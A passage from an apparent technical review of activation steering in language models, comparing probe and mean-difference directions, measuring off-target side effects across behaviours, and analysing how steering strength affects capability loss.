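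James–Stein shrinkage toward zero should make no difference once α compensates for the shorter vector. Shrinkage toward a related vector, or projection onto a plausible subspace, should help most when there are few examples. The advantage should fade as n grows, and eventually reverse if the subspace omits part of the true vector.

For erasure, increasing λ should leave the concept just as hard for a new linear probe to detect in the texts used to compute the edit, but raise the average change to the activations from LEACE's level to that of the orthogonal projection. If damage to the model's predictions also rises, heavy regularization is a poor choice when there are enough texts to estimate Σ well. With too few texts, some regularization should reduce the damage on new text, because LEACE otherwise fits its edit to noise in the covariance estimate.

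## Experiments on reading and steering directions

According to the theory, the vector that best detects a concept should generally differ from the one that best steers it. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by comparing a series of directions with side effects held equal. In almost every case, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. Tests of two methods that use covariance matrices do not equalize side effects, so their seemingly contrary results are not directly comparable.

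### A series of directions from probe to mean difference

Every direction in the series comes from one formula,

w = (C + λI)⁻¹v

rescaled to length one, where v is the mean difference and C the within-class covariance. A small λ gives a probe that adjusts strongly for covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because raw variances differ so much between models. τ is about 0.01 in their Llama model and several thousand in Gemma. They tried 13 values from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself.

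The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. They covered two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The truthfulness examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the sentiment examples came from 2,000 Yelp reviews. The directions were computed on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

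The experiments measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Steering toward truthfulness counted as effective if it raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment steering, each prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

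The experiments measured side effects as the Kullback–Leibler divergence on neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each model and concept, the budget was the divergence caused by a push along the mean difference that was a tenth as long as the activation, or a hundredth as long in Gemma. These budgets were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. Every other direction was scaled to cause the same divergence, so that none could look better just by disturbing the model more.

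### Where detection and steering peak

Detection was best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

Steering effects in the table are multiples of the mean difference's effect. A range of λ means that those values were indistinguishable from the best one in the data. For the last column, Sadeghi and Becker picked the λ that steered best on half the test examples and measured its effect on the other half. Numbers in brackets come from a control experiment with matched texts.

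| Concept | Model | Best λ/τ for detecting | Best λ/τ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ | Steering effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 (0.29) | 1.01 (1.04) |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 (0.19) | 1.10 (1.08) |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 (1.30) | 1.07 (1.87) |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 (0.22) | 1.31 (1.03) |
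| Sentiment | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 (0.34) | 1.56 (1.31) |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 (0.54) | 1.27 (0.99) |

For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21–64% as well as the mean difference, and no direction clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better.

Much of that sentiment gain arose because the directions came from reviews of up to 120 words, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words of a review. When the directions came from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. This control had the opposite effect on one result, truthfulness in Gemma. There, the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Even in that case,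 steering peaked at a higher λ than detection did.

Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the original experiment at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of fourteen. Steering peaked further toward the mean difference than reading did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. Their rule allows the best ranges for reading and steering to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 combinations they did not.

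It is less clear whether an intermediate direction beats the mean difference. The criterion, fixed in advance, was a gain of at least 10% that is statistically distinguishable from zero. An intermediate direction met it at 9 of 30 layers for truthfulness and 29 of 30 for sentiment, but the sentiment runs used the unmatched texts.

### Why the mean difference steers better

These results support the prediction that detection and steering favour different directions. The theory allows two explanations for why the mean difference steers better. Later layers might read the behaviour along the discriminant, with harm following the cost matrix Σ⁻¹, or they might read it roughly along the mean difference, with harm depending mostly on the length of the push. Two of Sadeghi and Becker's measurements together fit the second explanation better, although the paper does not draw this conclusion.

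In the first measurement, a push along the probe direction at λ = τ could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as a push along the mean difference for the same side effect. Since the divergence grows with the square of the length, the probe direction did 44–59% as much harm at equal length. If M were Σ⁻¹, it should have done more harm than the mean difference, because lowering λ turns the direction toward dimensions where activations vary less. If M were Σ, it should have done less harm, but probably by a much larger factor, since the variances of activations usually span orders of magnitude. The observed factor of about two is closer to what M = I predicts.

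The second measurement compares how far the probe direction and the mean difference move the behaviour at equal length. When we divide the original-text effects at λ = τ by the extra length of the push, the probe direction moves the behaviour less than 0.8 times as far as the mean difference in all six cases. If later layers read the behaviour along the probe, the probe would have moved it at least as far as any other direction of equal length.

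Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of the second explanation, in which the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. Under this assumption, the effect of another direction relative to the mean difference is the cosine between them times the ratio of the other push's length to the mean-difference push's length at equal side effect. At λ = τ, the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the other pushes were not long enough to make up for this. For truthfulness in Llama, the predicted relative effects were 0.38, 0.74 and 0.96 at λ = τ, 10τ and 100τ, and the measured effects were 0.21, 0.74 and 1.00. Across the six cases, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00.

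However, the formula underestimates the effect of some directions. For sentiment in Qwen, it predicts an effect of 1.19 at 100τ, but the measured effect was 1.51, so directions perpendicular to the mean difference must also affect the behaviour. The predictions for Gemma are all too low because its mean difference contains a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers it. This component also explains why Gemma's mean difference steers truthfulness despite detecting it barely better than chance (AUROC 0.60).

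Sampling noise could partly explain why the probe steered weakly. There were fewer examples than dimensions, so C had no inverse, and the small-λ end of the series was not the true Fisher discriminant. A noisy estimate of C makes the direction longer without increasing its steering effect. With far more examples, the best probe might steer better.

### Equal on neutral text, unequal on the task

A second experiment illustrates that interventions with equal divergence on neutral text can be unequal on a task. Sadeghi and Becker again matched the divergence on neutral text, but they replaced addition with a rotation, which turns the activation toward the steering direction while keeping its length. The rotation is stronger when the activation points away from that direction.

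For directions at τ and 10τ in Llama and Qwen, the rotation was up to ten times stronger on the task texts than on the neutral sentences. For the mean difference in Llama, the two strengths were about equal. The same budget therefore allowed a much larger intervention on the task for some directions than for others. Steering still peaked further toward the mean difference in all four cases where the rotation could reach the budget. An intermediate direction also beat the mean difference by 17–73%, but some of that advantage may come from the unequal interventions.

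Addition applies the same push to every text, so it avoids this flaw, but the push may still affect later layers more on some texts than on others. The divergence is also a single number, so it does not show whether another concept, such as formality, rose along with sentiment. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a push along the mean difference moves other concepts in proportion to their covariance with the target.

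### Carrying directions between models

Readout vectors and activation patterns should also transform differently under a change of coordinates. Suppose a matrix T converts activations of model A into activations of model B, and a matrix S converts them back. A push δ in A becomes Tδ in B. To preserve the scores, a readout vector r in A must become Sᵀr in B, because an activation h from B converts back to Sh, whose score is rᵀSh = (Sᵀr)ᵀh.

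Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between their three models on neutral text, with no concept labels, and moved each kind of vector by its own rule. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean differences. They did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but AUROC hides losses near its ceiling, and on a scale without a ceiling the count is 9 of 12. The 12 comparisons share three models, so they are far from independent.

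Swapping the rules gives clearer evidence that mean differences and probes are different kinds of object. Mean differences steered less well in all 12 comparisons when moved with the rule for probes. Probes lost nearly all their ability to detect the concept when moved into Gemma with the rule for pushes.

### Earlier comparisons

Earlier researchers usually compared only two vectors, a trained probe and the mean difference. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Li and colleagues (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that the mean difference can steer better than the probe, and Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the two can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when added to a model's activations.

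Im and Li ran a broader test on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering with the mean difference worked better than steering with a trained classifier's weights for all seven. When steered toward self-awareness, for example, the model chose the matching answer 80% of the time with the mean difference and 36% with the classifier's weights. On open-ended questions, the mean difference worked better for four behaviours and the classifier's weights for three.

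The length of the vectors may explain some of this. Im and Li found that the two vectors pointed in similar directions but that the classifier's was much shorter, and they tried multipliers only up to 3. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12. We would expect this if the mean difference was simply a much larger push that overshot on these questions.

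In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) equalized the lengths of the steering vectors but not their side effects. The mean difference changed the target behaviour more than a regularized discriminant did in both models they tested.

### SAND

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) proposes SAND, which can look like a covariance-adjusted steering vector. SAND divides each contrasting pair's activation difference by a measure of that difference's size, then adds up the results. The measure is ordinary length in one version and depends on the covariance matrix of the model's token embeddings in the other.

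SAND uses the covariance only to weight each pair, so its vector is a reweighted mean difference. It does not multiply that vector by the inverse covariance, as the Fisher discriminant does. In Llama 2 models, SAND vectors pointed almost the same way as the ordinary mean difference, especially in the middle and later layers.

The steering tests used 15 prompts for which Llama-2-7B's most likely next word was "king". Adding the SAND vector for gender at the last layer shifted probability toward "queen", and adding the one for capitalization shifted it toward "King". The French–Spanish vector, which should change neither gender nor capitalization, had little effect on them. When the vectors came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, the gender and capitalization vectors shifted probability the wrong way, and the French–Spanish vector shifted it toward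 capital letters.

The French–Spanish test is a small check for off-target effects, but Nguyen and Leng compared SAND only with principal components, used one steering strength, and did not equalize side effects. A principal component also has no natural sign, so steering with one may have moved the model the wrong way only because the sign was chosen badly. The experiment therefore does not show whether adjusting for covariance improves on the mean difference.

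### DynaSteer

In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer with a Fisher direction. Their method, DynaSteer, is meant to keep a model from making mistakes as it reasons through a maths problem. To collect examples, they paused the model after sentences where it was uncertain and let it finish the problem ten times. They kept the activation as a positive example if all ten answers were right and as a negative one if all ten were wrong. They then clustered the examples and computed a Fisher direction for each cluster, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage of the covariance.

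In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the Fisher directions with mean differences lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fisher direction | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| AMC23 (maths) | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 54.5% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, the largest being two problems out of 40, and Wang and colleagues do not report matching the side effects of the two versions. DynaSteer also uses the Fisher direction both as the vector it adds and as the detector, whose score determines how much to add. An activation that already scores as high as the average positive example gets no push. Replacing the Fisher direction with the mean difference therefore also replaces the detector, and the theory predicts that the mean difference is a worse one. With the mean difference,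 correct reasoning, which needs no push, got one 39% as strong as wrong reasoning did. The Fisher direction reduced this share.

DynaSteer also edits individual attention heads, which have far fewer dimensions than the full activation, so estimating their covariance takes fewer examples. This could make a Fisher direction more useful there than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment.

### Detecting with one vector and steering with another

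If the discriminant detects better and the mean difference steers better, an engineer could use a probe to decide when to steer and the mean difference to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with a third concept, whether the model lacks an answer. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions and steered it toward replying "I don't know". They wanted the model to abstain on uncertain errors, where it gave a wrong answer that it seldom repeated when asked again.

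Adding the mean difference to every question raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The best probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, which was clearly worse than the mean difference only in Llama.

Steering also made the models abstain on some questions they had answered correctly. For the same loss of correct answers, steering only the questions that the probe flagged produced larger gains than steering all of them: 29 points instead of 25 in Llama, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen, and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma. But flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first word worked about as well overall, so an engineer may not need a probe.

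## Measurements of off-target behaviour

Researchers have to measure many behaviours separately to find out which ones a push changes, and not just how much it changes in total. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours and found that side effects were common. Even the forecasts based on a linear map were far from accurate.

### Building the cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours range from empathy and humour to caution with numbers, and cover uses such as coding, tutoring and customer support. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They added these vectors at a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 behaviours for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

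A side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it, so the 96 test prompts covered six types, including ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), broken code, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions.

To keep the text coherent, the researchers limited each vector to a range of steering strengths at which no sampled response was too repetitive or rose more than 20% in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model. They then generated four responses to each prompt at each of five strengths within the range, or about 128,000 responses per model.

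A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated most behaviours in each response from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the rating to the steering strength. They averaged the slopes across prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range of steering strengths to get the total change in a behaviour's score. The cross-effect matrix contains these changes, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

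The matrix was fairly reproducible, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between two versions built from separate halves of the prompts. A second judge from another model family re-rated some of the responses, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. When one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings reached the target correlation of 0.70 on only four behaviours. The matrix is therefore a better guide to how language models rate responses than to how people would rate them.

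According to the linear theory, a weak push should change each score in proportion to the push's strength. A statistical test rejected a straight line for 12–23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but allowing for curvature improved the fit only slightly. These results support the prediction at moderate strengths but provide little evidence about stronger pushes, which the calibration excluded.

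### The pattern of side effects

Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% of the pairs tested in Gemma-3-4B and about half of those in the other two models. A typical steering vector had 22 to 33 side effects. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and 7% to 23% of significant effects exceeded half a point. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering it to explain its policies clearly when declining a request, which raised its initiative score by 1.09 points.

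Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This control covered six combinations of vector and behaviour, but the gap between random and steering vectors is very large. Sampling noise in a mean difference acts like an added random vector, so it probably explains few of the side effects.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, behaviours such as showing initiative, giving examples and explaining background concepts rise together while minimal answers and punchy writing fall, or the reverse. Ong and colleagues describe this as an axis from elaboration to terseness. The strongest shared pattern among the same 67 scores on unsteered text explains only 9–10% of their variance, so overlap between the judge's definitions alone does not explain the axis. Response length alone explains at most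 19% of the variance in the side effects.

One possible explanation is that prompts in the contrast sets that express a behaviour elicit fuller answers than prompts that suppress it, whatever the behaviour. If so, most mean differences would contain an elaboration component. Removing that component from the vectors and steering again would test this explanation. Removing it would not eliminate all side effects, since about half of the significant ones remain mostly intact when the elaboration pattern is subtracted from the matrix.

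The size of a side effect depends more on the measured behaviour than on the steered one. The measured behaviour alone explains 34–49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour alone explains 5–15%. This is compatible with the readout formula, because a behaviour with a long readout vector changes a lot under almost any push. (Some behaviours may also have more room to move on the four-point scale.)

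The theory also implies that a longer push causes more side effects in total. To test this, Ong and colleagues estimated how long each steering vector becomes by the time it reaches a later layer. The rank correlations between this length and the total side effect were 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 in the three models. Adjusting for the different steering strengths lowered them to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

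### Why similarity between steering vectors fails

Engineers often look for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. For behaviours left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening the activations before computing the similarity raised the two Gemma figures to 22% and 23%, but did not help in Qwen. An engineer would need to measure the side effects to know whether to whiten.

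A steering vector's similarity to the refusal vector also fails to predict its effect on refusals. Several earlier studies found that steering toward harmless traits can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Across the vectors that Ong and colleagues tested, similarity to the refusal vector had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusal, between −0.22 and −0.11. None of these correlations is clearly different from zero, but the data rule out a useful positive one, so low similarity to the refusal vector is not evidence that a steering vector is safe.

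Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect for steering A on B as for steering B on A. If the measured effects are a and b, the squared errors of any shared prediction add up to at least (a − b)²/2. For example, if a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, the best shared prediction is 0.1, which has the wrong sign for b. Its total squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.34 for predicting no effect in either direction.

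Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. These signs were reliable. When the researchers randomly split the prompts in half, both halves reproduced both signs for at least 95% of the opposite-signed pairs.

Cosine similarity's symmetry explains only part of its failure. If we split each cross-effect matrix into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, the symmetric part has 59–65% of the total squared size. That figure includes each behaviour's effect on itself, so the share for side effects alone is probably lower. Even so, a better symmetric measure could in principle explain much more than cosine similarity did.

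The readout formula is not symmetric: it predicts r_jᵀv_i for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, and r_iᵀv_j for the reverse.

In the toy reviews, the sentiment readout is (1, 0) and the mean difference is (4, 2). Suppose an engineer computes a formality vector from a separate set of texts in which the formal ones are more negative, and gets (−1, 2). The formality readout is still (0, 1). Adding the sentiment vector then raises formality by 2, while adding the formality vector lowers sentiment by 1. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero and does not reveal either effect.

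Some pairs of behaviours affect each other with opposite signs, which rules out two simple versions of the linear theory. If every steering vector were its behaviour's readout vector, the effects in both directions would equal r_iᵀr_j. If every steering vector were an activation pattern Σr, both effects would have the sign of the covariance between the two scores. Either way, the signs would always agree. They agree in 74–82% of the mutual pairs, so one of these versions may be roughly right for many behaviours. In the remaining pairs, a mean difference must contain something else, such as a confound, or the linear formula fails.

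A more direct test is to check whether side effects follow the covariance between scores on ordinary text. Ong and colleagues tried this on a subset of 26 steered behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, using the judge's ratings of 1,288 unsteered responses. Similarity between two behaviours' ratings predicted none of the variance in side effects. This is only weak evidence against the covariance prediction, because similarity between steering vectors also predicted almost nothing in experiments on subsets of that size.

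### Forecasting from steering vectors and readouts

Ong and colleagues fitted their linear forecast to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered responses. Ridge regression gave the map W from the edited layer to one four or five layers later, where a linear probe read each behaviour's score. The forecast for the effect of steering i on j is

r_jᵀWv_i

Unlike cosine similarity, this formula needs no steering vector for the affected behaviour, so it also applies to behaviours the model cannot be steered toward.

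The forecasts' score is a rank correlation, which measures how well the predicted order of changes, from most negative to most positive, matched the measured order. It covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours with reliable probes. The table gives results for steering vectors whose measured effects were left out of the fitting. The last row is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
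|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe applied to the steering vector | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe applied after the linear map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the true activation shift | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Refitted readout applied to the true shift | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

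A second test held out the affected behaviour instead of the steered one, and the linear-map forecast had correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. Including the behaviours with unreliable probes lowered its correlations to between 0.16 and 0.30 across both tests.

The linear forecast was more useful for predicting signs. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, well above the accuracy of always guessing the more common sign. However, cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% right among its own top 10%, and these differences are within the margin of error. The linear forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all of a vector's side effects. Both methods are of limited use for finding the largest effects. The linear forecast's top 10% included only 18–23% of the effects that were actually largest.

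To locate the error, Ong and colleagues steered the model, recorded how the later activations actually changed, and applied the same probes to that change. This removes any error in W, but it clearly improved the forecast only in Gemma-3-12B. The probes account for 79–90% of the shortfall from the noise limit in the Gemma models and for all of it in Qwen.

The researchers then fitted new readout vectors to the measured side effects of the other steering vectors. With these, the correlation roughly doubled in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen and reached 0.65 to 0.70 across the models. A linear readout of the shift can therefore predict side effects fairly well, but a probe trained on ordinary text is usually the wrong readout. (The refitted readouts are not a forecasting method, because they require an engineer to have measured many side effects already.)

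The original probes may have done poorly for several reasons. Ong and colleagues suggest that steering moves activations outside the range on which the probes were trained. The probes were also fitted with a ridge penalty, which mixes correlated concepts into one another's readouts. Finally, the vector that best detects a behaviour may not be the one that later layers respond to, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

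In all three models, the regularization penalty on the map W that gave the best forecasts was heavier than the one that best reconstructed the later activations. A heavier penalty makes W rely more on directions where activations vary a lot. Discarding all the low-variance directions did worse than reducing their weight gradually, which suggests that they still contain useful information.

### Perpendicular vectors that still interfere

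Researchers often try to prevent side effects by making the steering vectors perpendicular to one another. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B toward and away from each trait, and had a language model rate the answers to personality questions from 1 to 5.

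The table shows the results for Llama. Each number is the score when steering toward the trait minus the score when steering away from it. In the last two columns, every pair of steering vectors had a cosine similarity of almost exactly zero.

| Steered trait | Change in trait, original vectors | Largest side effect, original vectors | Change in trait, perpendicular vectors | Largest side effect, perpendicular vectors |
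|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

On average, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. Fluency was also lower than in an earlier study of the original vectors.

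The theory predicts that making steering vectors perpendicular to each other can fail to prevent side effects. A push leaves a second concept's score unchanged only if it is perpendicular to that concept's readout vector, rather than its steering vector. The toy steering vectors for sentiment and formality, (4, 2) and (−1, 2), are already perpendicular, yet each changes the other concept's score. Making the steering vectors perpendicular would be enough only if each one pointed along its own readout vector.

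The experiment does not rule out separating the traits with the right readout vectors. It may also understate any reduction in side effects, because the largest possible difference on the judge's scale is 4 and many of the scores were near their limits.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also reports that making trait vectors perpendicular barely changed behaviour. Its Big Five vectors were already nearly perpendicular, unlike those of Bhandari and colleagues, so there was little overlap to remove. The result is more informative for the study's third, less systematic collection of traits, because those vectors overlapped substantially.

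Traits that occur together in training text can create a side effect that this kind of projection does not remove. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters who each had two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the model showed neither habit by default. But steering it toward the first habit also produced the second, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of responses for the three characters tested. The same steering did not produce the second habit in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

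Hahm and colleagues then subtracted the part of the steering vector that lay along the second habit's steering vector. The second habit still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of responses. These are the highest rates across many layers and steering strengths, so the small changes mean little, but the subtraction clearly did not separate the two habits.

When a prompt asked the trained model to show the first habit and did not mention the second, the model also showed the second in 45–56% of responses. The link between the habits therefore does not depend on an accidental overlap in a steering vector. The model may infer the character from one habit and produce the other in later layers. To keep the second habit unchanged, an engineer would need a readout vector that accounts for those layers.

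### Where similarity gives useful information

Similarity between steering vectors can be more informative within a small family of related concepts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotions in a speech model, computed each emotion's vector separately from two groups of speakers to measure how distinct it was. The two vectors for anger had a cosine similarity of 0.65, barely more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. Happiness was equally hard to separate from surprise, but sadness was far from every other emotion. The size of the gap between an emotion's similarity to itself across speaker groups and its similarity to other emotions distinguished the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not.

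About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both vectors. A confounded contrast set can therefore distort the similarity check as well as the steering.

*PERSONA* (2026) tests one pair of personality vectors, for nervousness and carelessness, which have a correlation of 0.60. Steering toward nervousness also increased carelessness, as the positive correlation suggests, but this side effect was only 18% as large as the main effect, far smaller than a correlation of 0.60 would suggest.

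*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test using 20 human values, which psychologists arrange in a circle with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. It compared this arrangement with the similarities between steering vectors in Qwen3.5-9B. For mean-difference vectors, the rank correlation was 0.46 in the base model and 0.24 after instruction tuning. For vectors trained directly to change the model's outputs, the correlation was close to zero, even though they steered about as well.

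The methods whose vectors matched the circle more closely also had more orderly side effects, in that steering toward one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. The similarities between vectors therefore contain some information about side effects, at least for values whose relations are roughly symmetric. But two vectors can steer a value equally well and have very different similarities to other vectors, so success on the target is weak evidence about side effects.

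### Side effects on safety and social bias

The strongest evidence that side effects depend on the choice of vector comes from comparing several steering methods on the same target. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It steered refusal, hallucination and bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety and reasoning.

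Social behaviours, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting, were affected most, worsening by up to 76%. Typical changes both in these behaviours and in moral and political judgments exceeded 10% in Llama and were around 5% in the other two models, while changes in reasoning stayed below 2%.

Steering toward the same goal could have opposite side effects in different models, so a side effect measured in one model may not carry over to another. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%. The conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives smaller maximum shifts, of 19% and 21%.

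Two of the methods made Llama state fewer unsupported facts, but the first made it contradict a supplied text less often and the second made it do so more often. In the theory's terms, the increase in contradictions was avoidable, because the first method, also a linear edit, reduced unsupported facts without it. The methods edited different tokens and computed their vectors differently, so the vectors may not be the only cause of the difference in contradictions.

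Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a reason for the side effects but do not test it. Random interference between many concepts in superposition should spread small changes across unrelated behaviours. Their results are more concentrated than that, as is the elaboration pattern Ong and colleagues found. Directions shared by related behaviours, or confounds shared by many contrast sets, would fit the pattern better.

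Applying a steering vector only to prompts that resemble the target reduced side effects for refusal and hallucination but did not eliminate them. It worked less well for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary prompts, so the steering often switched on when not needed.

Steering can also change the wrong thing without the average score showing it. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

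Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours by concentrating the variance of activations in fewer directions. Under the linear theory, this could happen because a concept's activation pattern is Σr, the activation covariance matrix times the concept's readout vector. As a few directions come to dominate Σ, the patterns of different concepts turn toward those directions, even if their readout vectors stay the same. Steering with a mean difference would then change more unrelated scores for the same change in the target score. Comparing covariance matrices and side effects before and after fine-tuning would test this explanation.

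## Measurements of lost capability

Steering can also reduce a model's general abilities, such as its knowledge, reasoning or text quality. In most experiments, weak steering does little damage and sometimes raises test scores, while strong steering can make a model useless. The losses differ greatly between tests, so a model can have a good average score despite large losses on some of them.

### How damage should grow with steering strength

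A language model computes token probabilities by first multiplying the last activation by a matrix W, which gives each token a score called a logit. Adding αv to the last activation changes the logits by αWv. The difference between any two logits therefore changes in proportion to α, as does any other linear readout.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, by contrast, grows with α² for small pushes, because it is zero at α = 0 and can never be negative, which rules out a term in α. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive the α² term:

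divergence ≈ ½α² × Var(Wv)

The variance is over tokens, each weighted by its unsteered probability, and the error is of order α³. Raising every logit equally gives zero variance and leaves the token probabilities unchanged. For a push at an earlier layer, we replace Wv with the rate at which the logits change with α at α = 0.

Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%, and each unit of α raises B's logit by 0.1. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.0024. The log-odds of B are its logit minus A's.

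| α | Change in log-odds of B | Divergence | Quadratic formula | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | A |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 | A |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.019 | A |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.030 | B |
| 50 | 5 | 0.86 | 3.0 | B |

The preferred answer switches when α reaches about 4.05. The quadratic formula fails for very strong pushes because the divergence cannot exceed 0.92, its value when the model always answers B.

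Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions on which the model prefers the right answer, and some questions are always close to switching. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are spread evenly from −2 to 3, so that the model gets 60% of questions right. A push that raises them all by 0.1 increases accuracy to 62%, and the opposite push lowers it to 58%. Accuracy can therefore change in proportion to α, in either direction. If the push instead raises the log-odds on a random half of the questions and lowers them by the same amount on the other half, the changes cancel and accuracy stays at 60%.

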